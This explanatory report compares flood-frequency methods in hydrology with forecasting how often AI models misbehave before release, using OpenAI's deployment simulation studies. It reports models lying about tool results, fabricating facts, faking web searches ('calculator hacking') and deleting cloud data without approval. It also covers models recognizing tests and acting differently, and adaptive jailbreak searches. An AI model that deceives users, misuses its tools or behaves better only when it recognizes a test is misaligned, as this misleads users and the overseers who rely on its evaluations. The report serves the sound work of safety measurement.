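In *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows*, Hecht, Barth and colleagues (2022) examined how well such adjustments work when the trend is real. They generated artificial records with averages, spreads and trends like those of US rivers, then compared five ways of estimating the 10- and 100-year floods. One method assumed that flood behavior doesn't change over time, another let only the typical flood change, and two let the variability change as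 well. The fifth, quantile regression, estimated each flood level directly without assuming a particular distribution.

They found realistic cases in which it was worth modeling changes in both the typical flood and the variability, but how well each method did depended on the record. Quantile regression did especially well on records with strong negative skew and especially badly on those with strong positive skew. Hecht and colleagues list positive skew and increasing variability among the properties that make nonstationary modeling harder. Unfortunately, records with these properties are also the ones in which the largest floods stand out most from the rest or grow fastest.

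If the change was abrupt, the simplest response is to split the record at that point and use the part that better represents the river. In *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* (2025), Berton and Rahmani tried this at 84 US gauges, each with more than 100 years of data. At most of the 18 gauges on nearly undisturbed rivers, the later part gave the highest flood estimates, which they attribute to recent climate change. At several of the other 66, the earlier part gave higher estimates. They suggest that long-standing human alterations can weaken the climate's effect on floods.

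Splitting the record made estimates more reliable only up to about the 25-year flood, probably because it discards useful data along with outdated data. Splitting a century of peaks in the middle leaves 50, too few to estimate the tail well.

USGS's step model discards less data because it uses the old floods to estimate the spread and skew while letting the mean shift. This works only if the spread and skew stayed the same. A reservoir that absorbs small floods but overflows in large ones would change them too, so the old data would give a misleading estimate of the new tail.

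### When several models fit equally well

The River Eden in northern England shows why a good fit to past floods doesn't validate a projection. Faulkner and Warren had 53 annual peak flows from the gauge at Temple Sowerby, ending with water year 2016. The largest, in December 2015, reached 1,146 cubic meters per second.

When Faulkner and Warren used only time to explain changes in the floods, the stationary model ranked best. In a model where both location and scale varied with time, the estimate for rare floods more than doubled over the record. Under that model, the 2015 flood was also less exceptional for its time than one in 1968, although the 2015 peak was 75% higher. They found such results "difficult to believe".

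Adding annual rainfall improved the fit considerably. The next table compares models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with the number of parameters, so lower values are better.

| What the location depends on | What the scale depends on | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Time and rainfall | Nothing | 639.0 |
| Time and rainfall | Time | 640.5 |
| Rainfall | Nothing | 642.0 |
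| Nothing (stationary) | Nothing | 658.3 |

The three rainfall models give similar flood estimates when averaged over the record, but they differ in whether the river is changing. In the second model, the ratio of the 100-year flood to a typical flood increases every year, while the third has no trend. A difference of 1.5 in BIC corresponds to odds of only about two to one, so the data are weak evidence for choosing between a future in which extreme floods keep getting worse and one with no change.

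Faulkner and Warren preferred the third model because it is the simplest. Its estimate of the 100-year flood is 1,282 cubic meters per second, compared with 969 for the stationary model. Taking rainfall into account raised the estimate by about a third, even though the preferred model has no trend.

Faulkner and Warren advise against putting projected rainfall for 2070 into this model to forecast floods, because climate change affects floods through more than the annual total of rain. Storms may become more intense, and evaporation may change how wet the soil is when they arrive. A relationship that explains past differences between wet and dry years may not hold in a warmer climate.

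### What official guidance recommends

The US federal guidelines by England and colleagues provide no method for including nonstationarity in a flood estimate, as USGS points out. But a US Army Corps of Engineers bulletin on resilience to nonstationary conditions (USACE, 2026) requires an assessment of possible long-term changes for every project that relies on an analysis assuming stationarity.

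England has more detailed instructions. The Environment Agency's *Flood Estimation Guidelines* (2025) tell analysts to consider nonstationary methods when planning flood defenses, and to always run a stationary analysis as well. The goal is to estimate flood frequency under present-day conditions. Analysts should "never extrapolate the trend into the future", since past changes may not continue at the same rate. If a reservoir or similar project caused a sudden change, discarding the data from before the change may be better.

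One reason for caution is that many UK gauge records began only in the 1960s. They cover several decades with relatively few floods, followed by more frequent large floods since the late 1990s. This change could be a natural fluctuation, an effect of climate change, or both. Faulkner and Warren recommend at least 40 years of data for testing a trend, and warn that even then a convincing trend might disappear or reverse after another decade.

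The Environment Agency also suggests letting the median annual flood change over time and estimating how much larger the rare floods are from a stationary analysis of many similar rivers. A single river's record may contain enough ordinary floods to show that the median has changed, but it has too few extreme ones to show a change in the tail. The method still assumes that the ratio between the sizes of rare and ordinary floods has stayed the same.

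English engineers use climate projections to plan for further change. They increase the estimated flood by an official allowance, calculated relative to the climate of 1961 to 1990. If climate change has already made floods larger since then, applying the full allowance to a present-day estimate counts part of the increase twice. Faulkner and Warren still recommend applying the full allowance to the present-day estimate in most cases. The alternative is to use the nonstationary model to estimate floods in 1975, the middle of the baseline period, and apply the allowance to that estimate. They reserve this for the unlikely case that the analyst is confident climate change alone caused the trend.

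## How have forecasts made before release compared with real deployment?

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehavior with how often the models misbehaved after release. Only one model's forecasts were frozen before the researchers saw the outcomes. Of those 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, these 20 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. All 20 behaviors were common enough to count in a sample, so the comparison tests some assumptions behind forecasts of rarer behaviors but not those forecasts themselves.

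### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on simulated deployments drawn from the same pool of queries as the evaluation sets. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked theirs against real ChatGPT traffic. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation prefix (everything up to and including that message) and delete the rest.
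2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehavior, under fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The method forecasts by counting rather than by fitting a curve. It replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

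The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

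The sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model may be more likely to use a temporary chat or opt out, so the sample may underrepresent them.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but the researchers did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

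### Forecast and actual rates for GPT-5.4

The next table shows eight of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
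| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, whereas a forecast based on the old rate would have missed it. However, five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

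Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem, because some kinds of misbehavior are over 100 times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2's old rates predicted the actual rates about as well as the forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.88 and a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

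The researchers had planned to score each set of predictions by how probable it made the observed counts. On this score, the simulation beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average, so the study doesn't support the hypothesis that the simulation is more accurate (p = 0.66). The average would still slightly favor the old rates if calculator hacking were excluded.

Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split is partly circular, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviors will change.

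Luke and colleagues found something similar on US rivers. The stationary model was hard to beat overall but did worse on rivers that people had physically altered. An old rate is a good default for a new AI model, but it cannot be used to predict when the rate will change.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer may care more about whether a behavior's rate will rise or fall than about the exact rate. OpenAI's existing tests for this cover nine kinds of harmful content and use "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Over three releases, the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

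Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremism. None of the four models produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the actual rate rose, fell and rose again. Leaving out extremism narrows the gap, with the challenging prompts correct in 7 of 10 cases and the other method in 9 of 10. When the actual change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct out of 14.

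The evidence for the 92% figure is also thin, since only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4 and the rest are retrospective. The simulation's one wrong prediction was that GPT-5.2 would produce less sexual content than GPT-5.1. The rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, and the forecast based on the challenging prompts had also been for a decrease.

Challenging prompts can show how a model handles hard cases, but not how common those cases are. To convert test scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line on log scales to data from three earlier models and extended it to GPT-5.4. For help with nonviolent crime, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

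The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking and the test environment

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release using GPT-5 conversations, their automated search found it, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. Ordinary prompts can therefore reveal a new behavior if they are enough to trigger it. But this is only one example of a fairly common behavior, so it is weak evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

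The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the same behavior, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it produced about three flagged replies, while the actual rate implies about 70, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages after the release, or because the test environment doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

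actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / forecast)

The ratio in the first parentheses measures the error from the environment, since the model and traffic are the same and only the simulation differs from reality. The other ratio measures the error from changed prefixes, since the model and simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

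The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking forecast.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website. Calculator hacking is probably especially sensitive to such differences because it is a misuse of a browser tool.

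This result gives some support to the assumption in tail forecasts that evaluation queries resemble deployment queries. Over the few months between these releases, changes in traffic only modestly affected the rates of common behaviors. But the result also shows that realistic queries aren't enough if the model runs under different conditions in evaluation than in deployment. A larger evaluation set doesn't help, because every query in it runs in the same faulty environment.

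### Changes within one deployment

The researchers tracked weekly misbehavior rates for the three models that preceded GPT-5.4 while each was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between models. For the categories with the largest changes, the difference between models exceeded the variation within a deployment.

Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and other settings during that time. The rate that a forecast has to match depends on the measurement period. For GPT-5.4, the researchers used the period from 7 to 21 days after release, and a different two weeks might have made some forecasts look better and others worse.

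The researchers drew prefixes from a long period of past traffic to cover more kinds of conversation and reduce the effect of seasonal patterns. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Much older conversations also gave fairly accurate forecasts. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their tail forecasts. These conversations took place with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, only a little better than chance.

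Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. When the graders worked without it, the average WildChat error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that an outside auditor could make rough forecasts without OpenAI's data. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may represent OpenAI's traffic better than other companies'. It is also of little use for forecasting the behavior of agents that edit files and run programs.

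### Whether models can recognize a test

A forecast can also be too low if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. To see how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that it labeled 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests.

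The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved students asking for help with schoolwork or people informally testing the model.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about being tested, since a model can be able to recognize a test without thinking about it while working. In tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, results from simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real ones.

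In alignment tests, graders also more often judged that this awareness had affected the model's behavior. The study doesn't measure how much the awareness changed the rates of misbehavior. But if it lowers elicitation probabilities in a test, adding more queries of the same kind can't correct the forecast.

Simulations may be getting easier for models to recognize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, reports evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic isn't exact because that traffic came from several models, and newer models may simply mention testing more often.

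Some of this awareness comes from events that also occur in real use. One reply in a discussion of the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* cites tool errors and unexpected file changes in both real and simulated deployments.

### Forecasts for coding agents and later models

Coding agents are difficult to simulate because they act on real systems, where an unreleased model could do damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

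The researchers tested the simulator's realism by asking a judge model to tell simulated work from real work. The judge mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, which is about what random guessing would give. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so the result may overstate its realism. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it mistook simulated work by GPT-6 Astra for real work 42.6% of the time.

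OpenAI partly checked one of these simulations against actual use. The simulation, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the new model. However, some of the simulation's prefixes came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

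For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the data are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent.

Forecasts have also been hard to check over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies would violate its harassment policy, and warned that such estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 less than three months later, but by then it had changed its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

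The new simulation estimated harassment at 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no significant difference from GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, or in the traffic, rather than from a better model. A developer that improves its measurements has to rerun old forecasts with the new method to build a record of how accurate those forecasts were.

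The newer simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's real traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The newer simulation also showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had made the behavior look almost absent in GPT-5.4 too.

### What sampled rates leave out

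Deployment simulation can only count failures that appear in its sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They calculate that this rules out, at 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about 0.003%, assuming that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search catches any kind that appears ten or more times. A kind just below that rate could still occur almost 300,000 times in ten billion replies.

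The measured rates also don't show which queries are dangerous. The model answers each query only once, so a rate of 35 per 100,000 could mean that 35 queries always produce the behavior, or that all 100,000 produce it 0.035% of the time. The worst query's risk would be 100% in the first case and 0.035% in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing each query's elicitation probability.

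An evaluation environment that doesn't match deployment could distort a tail forecast even more than a count. In the earlier example, the line reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 at 2.4 billion queries. Suppose the environment had made every measured elicitation probability 20 times too low, which is about the size of the calculator hacking error. The line through the corrected values would reach 0.5 at nine million queries, so a twentyfold error in the measurements would produce a more than 250-fold error in the forecast deployment size.

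## What happens when the query mix shifts?

A small change in the query mix can multiply the number of rare failures while barely changing the rates of common ones. In OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real traffic, Williams and colleagues found that changes in the conversations caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5, but they studied only behaviors common enough to count. Rarer failures can come mostly from types of queries that make up a tiny share of traffic, and that share can grow tenfold unnoticed.

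### Why small shares matter in the tail

Suppose that ordinary queries fail once in 10 million times and a sensitive kind fails once in 1,000. If the sensitive kind makes up a share w of traffic, the overall failure rate is

r = (1 − w) × 0.0000001 + w × 0.001

The next table shows the effect of raising w from 0.01% to 0.1%. For comparison, the last row shows a common behavior that appears in 1% of replies to ordinary queries and 10% of replies to sensitive ones.

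| | Sensitive share 0.01% | Sensitive share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per billion, ordinary queries | 100 | 100 |
| Failures per billion, sensitive queries | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures per billion, total | 200 | 1,100 |
| Rate of the common behavior | 1.001% | 1.009% |

Only nine in 10,000 queries have changed type, but there are more than five times as many failures. The common behavior's rate has risen by less than 1% of its old value, and week-to-week variation would hide an increase that small. Even a random sample of 1,000 queries from the new traffic would have a 37% chance of containing no sensitive ones.

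When the query mix shifts, worst-query risk changes less than the number of failures does. If the sensitive kind of query produces all the highest scores, making it ten times as common has the same effect on the tail as handling ten times as many queries. On the line from the earlier example, this raises the forecast for ten billion queries from 0.58 to 0.70.

When the evaluation and deployment queries come from different distributions, the error formula that Schwarzer and Niekum derived gains another term:

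forecast − actual = Δ + T + C + a remainder

T and C are still the noise and curvature terms. For a deployment of N queries, Δ is the score that one in N queries would exceed under the evaluation mix, minus the score that one in N exceeds under the deployment mix. When the deployment mix has the heavier tail, Δ is negative and the forecast is too low.

On a straight tail, a tenfold rise in the dangerous share makes Δ about −2.3 steps, where one step is the rise in score when queries become about 2.7 times rarer. The typical noise in the earlier example with 44 evaluation queries was 3.2 steps. If the evaluation set already covers the dangerous kind of query well, even a tenfold shift may therefore cause less error than random noise. But the shift pushes every forecast in the same direction, so averaging forecasts from several evaluation sets doesn't remove this error.

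### Similar distributions with different tails

A developer might check for a shift by calculating a standard distance between the evaluation scores and the scores of recent traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that a small distance guarantees nothing about the scores far enough into the tail.

The proof covers two common measures of the difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the deployment scores, of the log ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give each score. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For any limit above zero that the developer sets on both measures, and any gap D, if N is large enough, some pair of distributions meets the limit but has one-in-N scores at least D apart.

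The proof constructs such a pair. The evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution, whose one-in-N score is log N. The deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that two in every N come from a copy shifted upward by log N + D. Those two are enough to raise the deployment's one-in-N score to at least log N + D. The distances between the distributions satisfy

KL divergence ≤ (3/N) log(1 + 2e^D)

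1-Wasserstein distance ≤ 2(log N + D)/N

Both limits shrink toward zero as N grows, while the gap in the tail stays at least D. For ten billion queries and a gap of 10, both distances are below 0.00000001. On the scale of elicitation scores, a gap of 10 is the difference between a probability of one in a million and one of 99.9%. A developer who sampled a million queries from the new traffic would have about a one-in-5,000 chance of drawing any from the shifted copy.

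The proposition shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common in real traffic. It also doesn't rule out a forecast with a large enough safety margin.

To choose that margin, the developer needs a limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than under the evaluation mix. Suppose that, for every level above some threshold, scores above that level are at most ρ times as common in deployment. The deployment's one-in-N score is then no higher than the evaluation mix's one-in-ρN score, so Schwarzer and Niekum suggest making the forecast for ρN queries instead of N. This accounts for the shift, but the forecast still has its usual noise and curvature errors.

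In the example with sensitive queries, ρ is at most 10, because neither kind of query has become more dangerous and neither share has grown more than tenfold. In the proof's pair with a gap of 10, ρ is about 44,000, even though both standard distances are tiny. A developer can measure the ratio only at scores that both samples reach, so any value of ρ further into the tail is an assumption.

### Testing only the mildest prompts

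Schwarzer and Niekum also used the password game to measure the effect of a severe shift. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts from the mildest family of jailbreaks, while each deployment set had 887 prompts from the other three families and four optimized attacks.

The mean squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical miss grew from a factor of 57 to about 5,200. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

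Most evaluation sets in the original game also lacked optimized attacks, so the absence of these attacks probably explains little of the increase. The other moderately difficult families had probably produced the highest evaluation scores, and the line started lower without them. Prompts much less difficult than the worst kind can therefore still improve a forecast.

A correction learned from other passwords with the same shift reduced the squared error to 1.18, which means forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 12. Learning the correction required scores from deployment sets that had already shifted. It could help a developer who faces the same shift repeatedly, but the experiment didn't test unforeseen shifts.

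### Gradual drift in real traffic

Recent usage studies show that traffic changes within months. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work-related messaging on consumer ChatGPT accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025.

The users are changing too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

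Individual users also change their habits. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A short beta test with new users could therefore miss tasks they try later. Jones and colleagues note that a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch between evaluation and deployment, but not for one that develops over time.

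New features change what people ask for. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. People also move their work from one product to another. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026. The share fell partly because coding was moving to Claude Code, its coding agent. An evaluation set drawn only from chats would contain less and less coding work, even if people were doing as much of it as before.

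Agents also make it harder to define a query. Anthropic's June usage report (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median was 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and Cowork products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. An agent can take many steps after one prompt, though, and Williams and colleagues write that a typical agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each of 300 steps had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the session would have a 0.3% chance of at least one failure. A developer who counted only human prompts would greatly underestimate the number of opportunities for failure.

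Hydrologists' experience with trends suggests responding to gradual drift by sampling the most recent traffic, without assuming that the trend will continue. The sample has to cover every product in which people will use the model. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

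None of these studies shows whether the most dangerous kinds of query have become more common. Their categories are so broad that a kind of query making up 0.01% of traffic could grow tenfold without visibly changing its category's total. OpenAI also excluded banned users, who may be especially relevant to forecasts of misuse, from its analysis of how habits develop.

### Sudden events

The query mix sometimes shifts too quickly for developers to collect a new sample. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic found that they were about as common on April 15 and dropped sharply the next day. Neither a sample from May nor an annual average would have shown this peak.

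A similar peak in the sensitive kind of query from the earlier example would raise the failure rate from 200 to 900 per billion queries. If the peak lasted two days, the average for a 30-day month would be only about 250. A developer who wants to know the risk on the worst day therefore needs a separate forecast for peak days.

Some shifts in the query mix are predictable, such as those around tax deadlines and weekends. Personal use rose from about 35% of Anthropic's chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical information. A developer can account for such shifts by sampling whole weeks and including past seasonal peaks. Past traffic is less helpful for an event with no precedent. Williams and colleagues list world events and new third-party tools among the possible causes of a shift. They also caution that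 their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

### Users who adapt

Some users choose their next query based on the model's last answer, so their queries aren't independent draws. For example, a user whose jailbreak fails can learn from the failure and write a better one.

A user may be able to reach a very rare query quickly by adapting their attempts. With independent draws, finding a one-in-ten-billion query takes about ten billion attempts on average. But if the user can tell when a change has helped, and reaches the query through ten successive improvements that take about ten attempts each, the search takes about 100 attempts. Real searches may be much harder, but the example shows why we can't tell from a query's rarity in past traffic how soon somebody will find it.

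An automated, adaptive search produced the optimized attacks in the password game. In the harder version, which had stricter instructions, Schwarzer and Niekum restarted the search from its first results for three of the four model sizes, the same three on which the attacks worked reliably.

The search could see the models' internal calculations, which users of a commercial chatbot normally can't, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The result therefore doesn't show how quickly real users would break a frontier model.

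Using recent traffic helps less with adaptation than with drift, because before a release all of that traffic comes from people using earlier models. Nobody outside the company has had much chance to look for the new model's weaknesses.

### Reweighting by kind of query

If a developer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting can update a forecast without testing any new queries. Let w_k be the expected share of kind k in deployment, and r_k the average elicitation probability of the evaluation queries of that kind. The forecast failure rate is

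r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where K is the number of kinds. If kind k has a share v_k of the evaluation set, this is the same as giving each of its queries a weight of w_k/v_k. For a tail forecast, the developer reweights the exceedance curves instead:

S(ψ) = w₁S₁(ψ) + w₂S₂(ψ) + … + w_K S_K(ψ)

S_k(ψ) is the share of kind k that scores above ψ. The developer then fits the line to this combined curve.

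Reweighting also lets a developer test rare kinds of query more heavily. In the earlier example, 1,000 random queries from the old traffic would have a 90% chance of containing no sensitive ones. An evaluation set with 500 queries of each kind can measure both elicitation probabilities. Each sensitive query gets a weight of 0.0002, and each ordinary query a weight of about 2. If the estimates are accurate, the forecast is 200 failures per billion. When the share of sensitive queries grows tenfold, the developer raises their weight to 0.002 and gets the new figure of 1,100 per billion.

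Williams and colleagues propose extending deployment simulation to rarer failures in a similar way. Deliberately sampling riskier conversations would make these failures easier to find, and weighting the results would correct for the skewed sample.

The method assumes that each kind of query stays as dangerous as it was in the evaluation. Adaptive users can break this assumption without changing each kind's share of queries. If people find better jailbreaks, the elicitation probabilities of jailbreak queries rise, and the old value of r_k for that kind is too low.

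Small shares are also hard to measure. Suppose a classifier catches every sensitive query but wrongly flags one ordinary query in 1,000. It flags about 0.11% of all queries when the true sensitive share is 0.01%, and about 0.2% when the true share is 0.1%, so a tenfold rise looks like less than a doubling. The developer can correct for this if they know the classifier's false positive rate precisely, but a small error in their estimate of that rate could be larger than the sensitive share.

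The estimate is unstable when a kind of query has few examples in the evaluation set, because reweighting adds no information about other queries of that kind. If only one query represents the kind and the kind's share grows tenfold, that query's weight also grows tenfold, along with any error from treating it as typical.

If a kind of query is absent from the evaluation set, v_k is zero and there is nothing to reweight. If a new kind makes up one in a million deployment queries, its expected failures could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 per billion deployment queries, depending on an elicitation probability that nobody has measured. Williams and colleagues warn that correcting a skewed sample won't be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

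In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of its own staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations before restoring limited access. If the old evaluations contained no tasks of comparable length, reweighting them could not have predicted these failures. But both the model and the tasks were new, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the change in use.

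## What happens when the model or its surroundings are updated?

An update can make an old forecast wrong even if users keep sending the same queries. An elicitation probability describes how the whole system responds to a query, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are only one part of that system. A new system prompt, safety filter, tool, memory feature or change to the serving software can also change the tail. Hydrologists would call each of these a regime change.

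Developers update AI products often, and many updates don't change the product's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch.

### Three updates with the same test scores

In the running example, the fitted line gives a worst-query risk of 0.017 for 100,000 queries. If safety training squared every query's elicitation probability, a probability of 0.0001 would become 0.00000001. Squaring doubles −log p, which lowers every elicitation score by log 2, or about 0.69. The line would keep its slope, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall to about 0.0003.

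The improvement is much smaller further into the tail, where the forecast for ten billion queries falls only from 0.58 to 0.34. The forecast is also no more reliable than before. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail's shape doesn't change, so a forecast that was too low can stay too low.

Now suppose the training squares the behavior's probability on every query except the riskiest 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the training data contained nothing like them. A random evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these exceptions. In that case, its scores and the resulting forecast would be the same as if the training had worked on every query. But the tail bends beyond the range of the data, and the true worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is still 0.017.

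A developer could also get those scores by training on the evaluation queries. If this squares those queries' probabilities of eliciting the behavior and changes nothing else, the evaluation set no longer represents deployment.

| What the update squares | Forecast for 100,000 | True value | Forecast for ten billion | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Every query | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
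| All but the riskiest one in 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Only the evaluation queries | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

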